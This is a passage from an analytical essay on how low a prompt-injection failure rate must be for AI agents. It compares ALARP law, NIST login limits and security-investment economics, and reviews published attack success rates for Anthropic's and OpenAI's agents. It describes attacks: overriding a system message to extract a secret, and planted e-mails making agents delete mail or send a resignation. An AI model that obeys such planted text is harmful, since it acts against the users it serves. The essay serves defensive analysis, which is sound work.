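British safety law mostly avoids fixed numbers. It requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an owner may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

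HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces part of this approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, which divided risks into three regions. The top region contains risks that are unacceptable whatever the benefit, and the bottom region contains risks small enough for most people to accept. In the middle region, the owner has to keep reducing the risk until the next precaution costs far too much for what it achieves.

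For an AI model, this would make the tolerable failure rate an upper limit rather than a target. Suppose the shop's chatbot fails on 8% of conflicts, below its 10% limit. In IH-Benchmark, a few extra sentences of wording removed more than two-thirds of failures. The same reduction would save the shop about $5,000 a year for perhaps an hour's work, so the shop should add the wording even though its chatbot already passes.

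The rule can also require precautions that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject. A precaution that costs the mailbox provider $100,000 a year and cuts the expected loss from $50,000 to $10,000 would fail that comparison because it saves only $40,000. But a cost of 2.5 times the benefit isn't clearly grossly disproportionate, so the rule might still require it. HSE gives no formula for deciding what is grossly disproportionate, but it says that the bigger the risk, the more an owner should be willing to spend relative to the benefit. The law covers people's health and safety, so the provider would be applying the principle voluntarily.

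Inspectors usually decide whether a risk is ALARP by comparing the owner's precautions with recognised good practice, which HSE works out with employers, trade unions and others. This works well for guard rails, because a rail that prevented falls last year will prevent them this year. But good practice against an adaptive attacker can stop working once somebody designs an attack for it, as happened to the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A company could follow good practice and still have a model that is easy to attack, so it would also have to keep testing its defences.

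### False matches and limits on attempts

Rules for logging in come closest to what an AI deployment needs, because they were written with attackers in mind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires face and fingerprint systems to accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 comparisons. That limit applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger. NIST has a separate target of under 7% for impostors who use something like a photograph or a fake finger. The second figure is 700 times the first, although both measure how often the same system accepts the wrong person.

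NIST also limits failed attempts. After five failures in a row, or ten if the system can detect fakes, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new try. After 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection, the system switches to another method. An impostor with a 1 in 10,000 chance per try would have about a 1% chance of getting in within 100 tries. Someone with a good fake and a 7% chance per try would have about a 50% chance within ten, if the tries were independent. This is one reason NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical device, such as the owner's phone, which the impostor would have to steal first.

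One-time codes work the same way. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so an attacker who gets 100 guesses has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. NIST chose 100 as the limit to stop guessers without locking out too many honest people who make mistakes.

NIST's limit on false matches was once 1 in 1,000. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the change to 1 in 10,000 partly to better technology, so the limit reflects what manufacturers can achieve as well as how much harm is acceptable. Limits for AI models will probably develop the same way, which is reasonable as long as nobody assumes the best available model is safe.

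Injecting instructions differs from guessing a password or code in two ways. An attacker who guesses a code wrong learns only that one number out of a million is wrong, but one whose injection fails may learn how to write a better one. A login page can also detect and count every failed guess, whereas a mailbox assistant that ignores a malicious e-mail may treat it as ordinary junk, and the provider can't limit attempts it doesn't recognise.

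### How much to spend on lowering the rate

The tolerable-rate formula takes the accepted loss as given. Economists would ask instead at what point further security costs more than it saves. The best-known answer is the Gordon-Loeb model, from 2002, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains for general readers. Let v be the probability of a breach at present, L the loss from one, and s(z, v) the probability that remains after the company spends z on security. The company should choose the z that maximises:

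(v − s(z, v)) × L − z

The model assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. For two broad families of s, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best z is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v × L. For the mailbox provider facing an expected loss of $5 million a year, the best z would be at most about $1.8 million a year.

The 37% figure doesn't always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that satisfy all of the model's assumptions but in which the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. If one assumption is relaxed slightly, the best spending can approach 100%. Nobody knows the shape of s for prompt injection, so the provider should treat 37% as a rough guide at best.

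Willemson also points out that the model omits any increase in the attacker's costs. The equation therefore can't show the benefit of discouraging attackers by making each attempt more expensive.

### Who sets the accepted loss

The person who sets the accepted loss is often not the one who suffers it. When a thief empties a mailbox, the user loses the $5,000, or the people who wrote to the user do. Xu and colleagues note that providers often disclaim responsibility for such losses. CSIS describes the result as a chain in which AI vendors pass the risk to the businesses that deploy their models, and those businesses pass it to consumers.

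Suppose the mailbox provider has to pay only $100 of each $5,000 loss. If it is willing to pay $50,000 a year, the formula gives a tolerable failure rate of 1 in 200 per user, fifty times higher than before. At that rate, the assistant would lose 500 mailboxes a year, and users would bear nearly $2.5 million of the damage without having agreed to it.

Later work on the Gordon-Loeb model corrects for this by adding other people's losses to the company's own when calculating how much security society would want. The tolerable failure rate should likewise be based on the whole $5,000, whoever pays it. A company that pays only a fiftieth of that has little reason to do this unless a regulator, a court or its customers insist.

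Even the corrected figure is an average over people with very different risks. Xu and colleagues simulated an insurer that charged every customer of an agent the same price. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial businesses underpaid by up to $55,000. A single failure rate for all users similarly ignores differences in risk. At 1 in 10,000, an attacked user has an expected loss of 50 cents a year, which many people would accept for the time the assistant saves. But a journalist with confidential sources may face a hundred times as many attempts, and a leak could put someone in prison.

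Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, staff at HSE, the British safety regulator, consider the risk to hypothetical people in the most danger as well as the total risk to everyone. If a precaution moves risk onto other people, they subtract that risk from the precaution's benefits. A mailbox provider that followed this approach would calculate a separate limit for users like the journalist. If it couldn't meet that limit, it would tell them so or switch off the assistant's ability to send email.

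## Whether any failure rate above zero is acceptable under attack

A provider that switches off sending for the journalist but leaves it on for everyone else has accepted that attackers will hijack some of its users' mailboxes. Some security researchers would switch sending off for everyone, because they think no failure rate above zero is low enough to protect anything valuable when an attacker chooses the input.

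### The case for zero

The argument has four steps:

1. Attackers search for inputs that make the model fail.
2. If such an input exists, they will find it.
3. A control that attackers can beat isn't a security boundary.
4. High-stakes actions therefore must not depend on the model following its instruction hierarchy.

Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. If websites' defences against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, criminals would break into the sites almost at once.

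Willison argues that parameterised queries work every time if programmers apply them correctly, contrary to the common reply that no security fix does. A programmer who forgets to parameterise a query can correct the mistake and restore full protection. Retraining a model on a successful injection doesn't guarantee protection, because the model may still follow the next one.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reached a similar view after attacking GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024 with a trained instruction hierarchy. Rehberger's Embrace The Red post, *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, describes single user messages that overrode the system message, including its rule against revealing a secret code. The hierarchy helped a little, since the injections wore off sooner as the conversation continued. But Rehberger concluded that the ranks "are not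 trust boundaries" and that developers shouldn't rely on system messages alone to protect data or control sensitive tools. The testing was informal, done over a weekend on a model that is now old, but one successful override is enough to show that nothing enforces the ranking.

In the December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that no product can entirely remove the risk of prompt injection and tells buyers to beware of any that claim to "stop" it. David C advises developers to concentrate on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, and likes a rule from a conversation on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that had just opened a stranger's e-mail could then do only what the stranger could, so it could not forward the user's inbox.

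David C adds that an LLM may not be a good fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. This is less absolute than Willison's position because it allows LLMs in systems that can tolerate that risk.

### How far the argument holds

Attackers search only where they expect to gain something, and Herley's work suggests that most people's mailboxes aren't worth the effort. This should reassure an individual more than a provider, which has a problem if even a few among millions of strangers are determined attackers.

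Attackers won't necessarily find every failure that exists, because finding one may cost more than they can afford. If one text in 100 works and each try costs five cents, an attacker who tries texts at random will spend about $5 per success. If only one in 100 million works, the average cost is $5 million. Real attackers do much better than random search, as the adaptive attacks on published defences showed, so the true cost would be lower.

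A public challenge in 2026 suggests how hard the search has become. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an e-mail assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, gave it a secret and some rules against obeying e-mails, and invited strangers to get the secret out by writing to it. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. Even if the attempts were independent, by the rule of three this result is still compatible with a success rate of 1 in 2,000 per attempt, while the mailbox provider in the worked example needed 1 in 150,000. The participants also averaged only three attempts each, which left them little room to adapt.

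Willison accepted that the labs' training seems to have made injection much harder, but still advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. Since he specified irreversible damage, he might tolerate some failures that the owner could undo.

Zero can't be the standard for a security boundary, because even encryption doesn't meet it. Someone who guesses a random 128-bit key has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. Security engineers ignore that chance because they can calculate it, it is extremely small, and skill doesn't improve a guesser's odds. But a model's developer has to estimate its failure rate from a sample of attacks, the rate is often above 1 in 1,000 on hard tests, and a more skilled attacker can raise it.

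The strict view is more convincing if it demands a very low failure rate on the worst input rather than a rate of zero. If a model failed less than once in a trillion tries on the most effective text anybody could write, it would be harder to beat than a random eight-letter password, and it would be odd to refuse to rely on it. Nobody can show that any current model is this reliable, so for now high-stakes actions shouldn't depend on the model. That could change if developers become able to demonstrate such reliability.

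### Has anyone proved that prevention is impossible?

In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that "we know" prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

A reader replied that the paper Schneier had linked to was about jailbreaks and proved nothing about injections. If so, it doesn't support the claim it was cited for. Jailbreaks come from users, whom the model is supposed to obey within limits, while injections come from planted text, which a system could in principle handle separately. Another reader argued that two parties who share information can always hide a message from an observer who lacks it, so no filter can catch every attack. That may be true of a filter that understands less than the model it protects,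 but it doesn't show that the model must obey the hidden message after reading it.

A model gives every possible next token some probability, so it always has some chance of producing a forbidden command, whatever its training. However, that chance could be smaller than the chance of a hardware fault, and ordinary code around the model can still block the command.

The other concerns messages that are identical to genuine ones. Suppose a user tells the mailbox assistant to deal with routine requests from the accounts department, and a thief takes over that department's e-mail account. The thief sends exactly the request that the department might have sent. If the assistant sees the same input in both cases and obeys with probability a, then:

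failure rate under attack = a

refusal rate for the genuine request = 1 − a

When an injected instruction perfectly imitates a genuine request, the assistant's rate of obeying the imitation and its rate of refusing the genuine request always add up to 1. It can therefore avoid being fooled only by refusing every genuine request of that kind. A human secretary would face the same limit. But most injections ask for something the user would never want, and a good enough model could learn to spot that.

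CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google DeepMind, is a partial counterexample for whole systems, though not for models. It guarantees some protection even if the model reading untrusted text follows every injected instruction. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. One model receives only this request and turns it into a short program: open the notes, extract the address, fetch the document, send it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address. The software that runs the program records that the address came from an untrusted source. If the address isn't on a list of trusted recipients, the software can prompt the user for approval before sending.

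An injection in the notes can make the second model return the thief's address, but it can't add a step to the program or put that address on the trusted list. An earlier design by Willison also used two models but didn't track where data came from, so a thief could have swapped the address unnoticed.

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that prompt injection isn't fully solved. Someone has to write and maintain the rules about who may receive what, and users may tire of approving exceptions. Planted text could still make the second model return a false summary. An agent whose next step depends on what it reads, such as a coding agent following a project's README, would be hard to build this way.

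So it is possible to prevent some harmful actions completely, with some loss of convenience. It is an open question whether anyone can do the same for a model that reads strangers' text and then acts freely on it. Other specialists express their doubts with less certainty than Schneier, who says "we know". David C thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Rehberger allowed that a new architecture might solve it one day.

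### People fall for tricks too

Companies already rely on staff whom attackers can fool. Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing e-mail in March 2025 while jet-lagged. Employers know that some employees will be fooled, and they keep using e-mail anyway. They limit what each employee can approve, watch for unusual payments and absorb some losses.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that AI agents need the same treatment, because the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like ordinary office correspondence and worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests that used a particular user request. OpenAI says that filters which screen incoming text don't usually catch attacks this well developed, because recognising one is as hard as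 recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employee has rules to follow, but the employer expects some customers to lie or make threats and some of the lies to work, so its software limits how much each customer can get back. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent as on a human in its position.

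In December 2025, OpenAI drew a similar parallel, which The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls misleading. Phishing exploits human weaknesses such as haste and trust, and employers can train people to resist it, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. The article accuses OpenAI of shifting responsibility for that flaw onto users, or at least of making it seem acceptable.

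The point about responsibility is fair, since only the developer can retrain the model. But the point about training works against the critics, because developers can also train models, and doing so has helped. Against human attackers who adapted as they went, Guo and colleagues' trained version of GPT-5-Mini failed 11.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the original. In Anthropic's browsing test, with no safeguards around the model, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5, a drop of nearly 90% that few employers could claim from phishing training. Progress isn't uniform, though, since Anthropic reports 29.7% on the same test for Claude Mythos 5.

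The Economist made a more general case for tolerating failure. Victorian engineers couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron, so they overbuilt, and many of their works are still standing. Builders of AI systems should likewise plan for unreliable parts and add redundancy. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly agrees that this is the right way to build software on LLMs, but not for security, because an attacker, unlike traffic on a bridge, looks for the weakest part. A spending limit enforced in ordinary code still holds under attack.

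### Limited losses and visible attempts

The two sides disagree less in practice than in their slogans. OpenAI wants ordinary software to cap refunds, and David C wants it to constrain whatever a model can do. The refund bot suits both, because the company can afford the most it could lose and every dishonest request leaves a record under a customer's account. A 1% failure rate there is a business expense, and even Willison's advice about irreversible damage doesn't rule it out.

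They disagree more about the mailbox assistant. Nobody can take back a leaked message, and some harmful actions that leak nothing are also hard to undo. In one attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found, a user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted e-mail made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says the agent now catches that attack. Failed attempts are also hard to notice.

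OpenAI uses Safe Url to try to limit the loss from successful attacks. Most attacks on ChatGPT try to make the assistant send secrets from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI says that the model usually refuses. If it doesn't, Safe Url is meant to detect that information from the conversation is about to leave, and either ask the user to confirm it or block it. Willison also thinks the route out is usually the easiest part of a data theft to remove. They can still disagree about whether the block covers every route. Microsoft had several such protections on Copilot, and the EchoLeak attack bypassed them all.

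An unlimited loss can't be the whole objection, though. Executives let human assistants read their mail, knowing that a convincing caller might fool one of them, and nobody can limit that loss either. Human assistants differ from AI models more in how attackers can work against them. A con artist can't rehearse on an exact copy of an executive's assistant, and a story that fools one assistant won't fool a hundred thousand others on the same morning. An assistant who gets a strange request may also mention it to a colleague.

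A provider can narrow this gap by logging what its assistants ignore, blocking copies of a known attack and limiting what any assistant can send. Once it has done and tested these things, it can reasonably tolerate some successful injections, as a bank tolerates some fraud. For a mailbox assistant or coding agent without such limits, the strict view is the better guide.

### What Anthropic accepted for its browser agent

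The history of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, shows what one developer considered good enough at each stage. The agent can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the user's logins, so an attacker who hijacks it can do most of what the user can.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that attacks on Claude succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, a planted e-mail got Claude to delete the user's e-mails without asking. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic began the pilot in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers. It blocked financial sites, looked for testers whose work wasn't safety-critical, and had Claude ask before purchases and other risky actions. It wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before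 a wider release.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) praised Anthropic's openness but called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that ordinary users could judge the risks. Two days earlier, he had written that nobody could build such a browser extension safely. The 11.2% was for an autonomous mode that Anthropic didn't recommend, so someone who read each confirmation request carefully would have been safer than that figure suggests.

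These are the rates Anthropic published as the extension and its models developed. Those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are with thinking on:

| Stage | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
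| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The same 129 environments | 3.70% | 0% |

In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan, while warning that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. Most of that autumn's improvement came from the safeguards. On the November test, the older Claude Sonnet 4 failed 10.7% of the time with the old safeguards. Changing only the safeguards lowered this to 2.0%, while changing only the model, to Opus 4.5, lowered it to 7.6%.

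Opus 4.8 almost never failed the earlier test, according to Anthropic's card for the model, so the company hired professional red-teamers to find new attacks in more complicated web environments. They developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic tried the same ones on its other models, so the results may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 had a failure rate of 31.5%, but because the new test was harder, this doesn't show that Claude had become easier to hijack since November. With safeguards, attackers still succeeded at least once in five of the 129 environments (3.9%).

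The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5's zero holds only with auto mode on. Without auto mode, Claude Sonnet 5 was more resistant than Opus 5, at 0.93%.

After Opus 5 came out, Anthropic released the Claude in Chrome extension on every paid plan and let it act without asking for approval each time. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a test of Anthropic's current attacks against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, roughly the agent Anthropic had released with a measured attack success rate of 1.4%. The attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time with those safeguards and 17.6% of the time without them.

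In November, the safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Opus 4.5, but they stopped only about one in 20 of the newer attacks. The settings differed, since Opus 4.5 used extended thinking only in the later test. The newer attacks were also probably better than anything criminals were using in 2025, so early users didn't necessarily face a 16.7% risk. But the rate Anthropic relied on when it widened access depended heavily on which attacks it knew about at the time, and the same may be true of the current figures. On the newer test, with the injection detectors and the action classifier on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic rated low-severity.

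In August 2026, Rehberger reported an attack that got past Claude Code's auto mode about 80% of the time. However, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later agreed that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions.

As the failure rate fell, Anthropic also relaxed some of the limits on damage. Claude used to have no access to financial sites, and now it asks permission first. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still warns users that "the risk is not zero" and that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in their browser. It strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. Anthropic evidently doesn't consider zero failures in 129 environments enough reason to trust the agent with a bank account or to take responsibility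 for any failures that remain.

A wider release also needs a lower failure rate to keep the total number of victims the same. Suppose the extension went from 1,000 users to a million, each facing as many attacks as before. To keep hijackings at the pilot's level, the rate would have to fall from 11.2% to about 1 in 9,000, and showing that would take about 27,000 independent trials without a failure. Anthropic could reply that a million users also get a thousand times the benefit, and that each of them is safer than a pilot user was. That defence is reasonable, provided the users understand the risk they are taking.

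Rehberger has a different worry, about products that launch with a known weakness and come to no harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) describes how Rehberger borrowed the term in its title from Diane Vaughan, who coined it for organisations that get away with breaking their own safety rules and gradually stop taking them seriously. This pattern is one explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. David C fears a slower version of it. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had gone up without protection, and it took a decade of break-ins and leaks to make safe defaults normal.

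Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern exactly, because it kept making its tests harder and published the results. But a year without a publicised disaster is weak evidence that the remaining risk is small, especially if few skilled attackers have tried.

### Whether anyone sets a numerical limit

Anthropic's announcements about the browser extension don't specify a failure rate that would have stopped a release. The closest they come is the phrase "much closer to zero." OpenAI's March 2026 article sets a qualitative goal that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive data shouldn't happen silently or without safeguards. Meta's Rule of Two limits the combination of powers an agent may have, whatever the failure rate.

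Official guidance is similar. David C bases the advice for the National Cyber Security Centre on ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard for AI security, and gives no figure for how much risk may remain. David C also cites OWASP, a non-profit that puts prompt injection first in its list of common security flaws in LLM applications. Developers can use that ranking to decide what to work on, but not to judge when they have done enough.

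Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, like the recruiter's tool in David C's example. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and resilience against outsiders who try to exploit a system's weaknesses. Providers have to state their system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't define "appropriate".

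Whether a model met a legal limit on the share of successful attacks would depend on which attacks were tested. Under a 2% limit, the November 2025 agent would have passed the test used at the time but reached eight times the limit on Anthropic's later test. If the rule fixed a set of attacks, developers would train on them until the score meant little. NIST's limits for fingerprint readers avoid this problem because an impostor's fingerprint doesn't become a better match with practice. A workable limit for a model would have to specify the attacker as well as the rate. For example, it could require that an independent team with new attacks, 1,000 attempts and $10,000 fail in 99 out of 100 scenarios.
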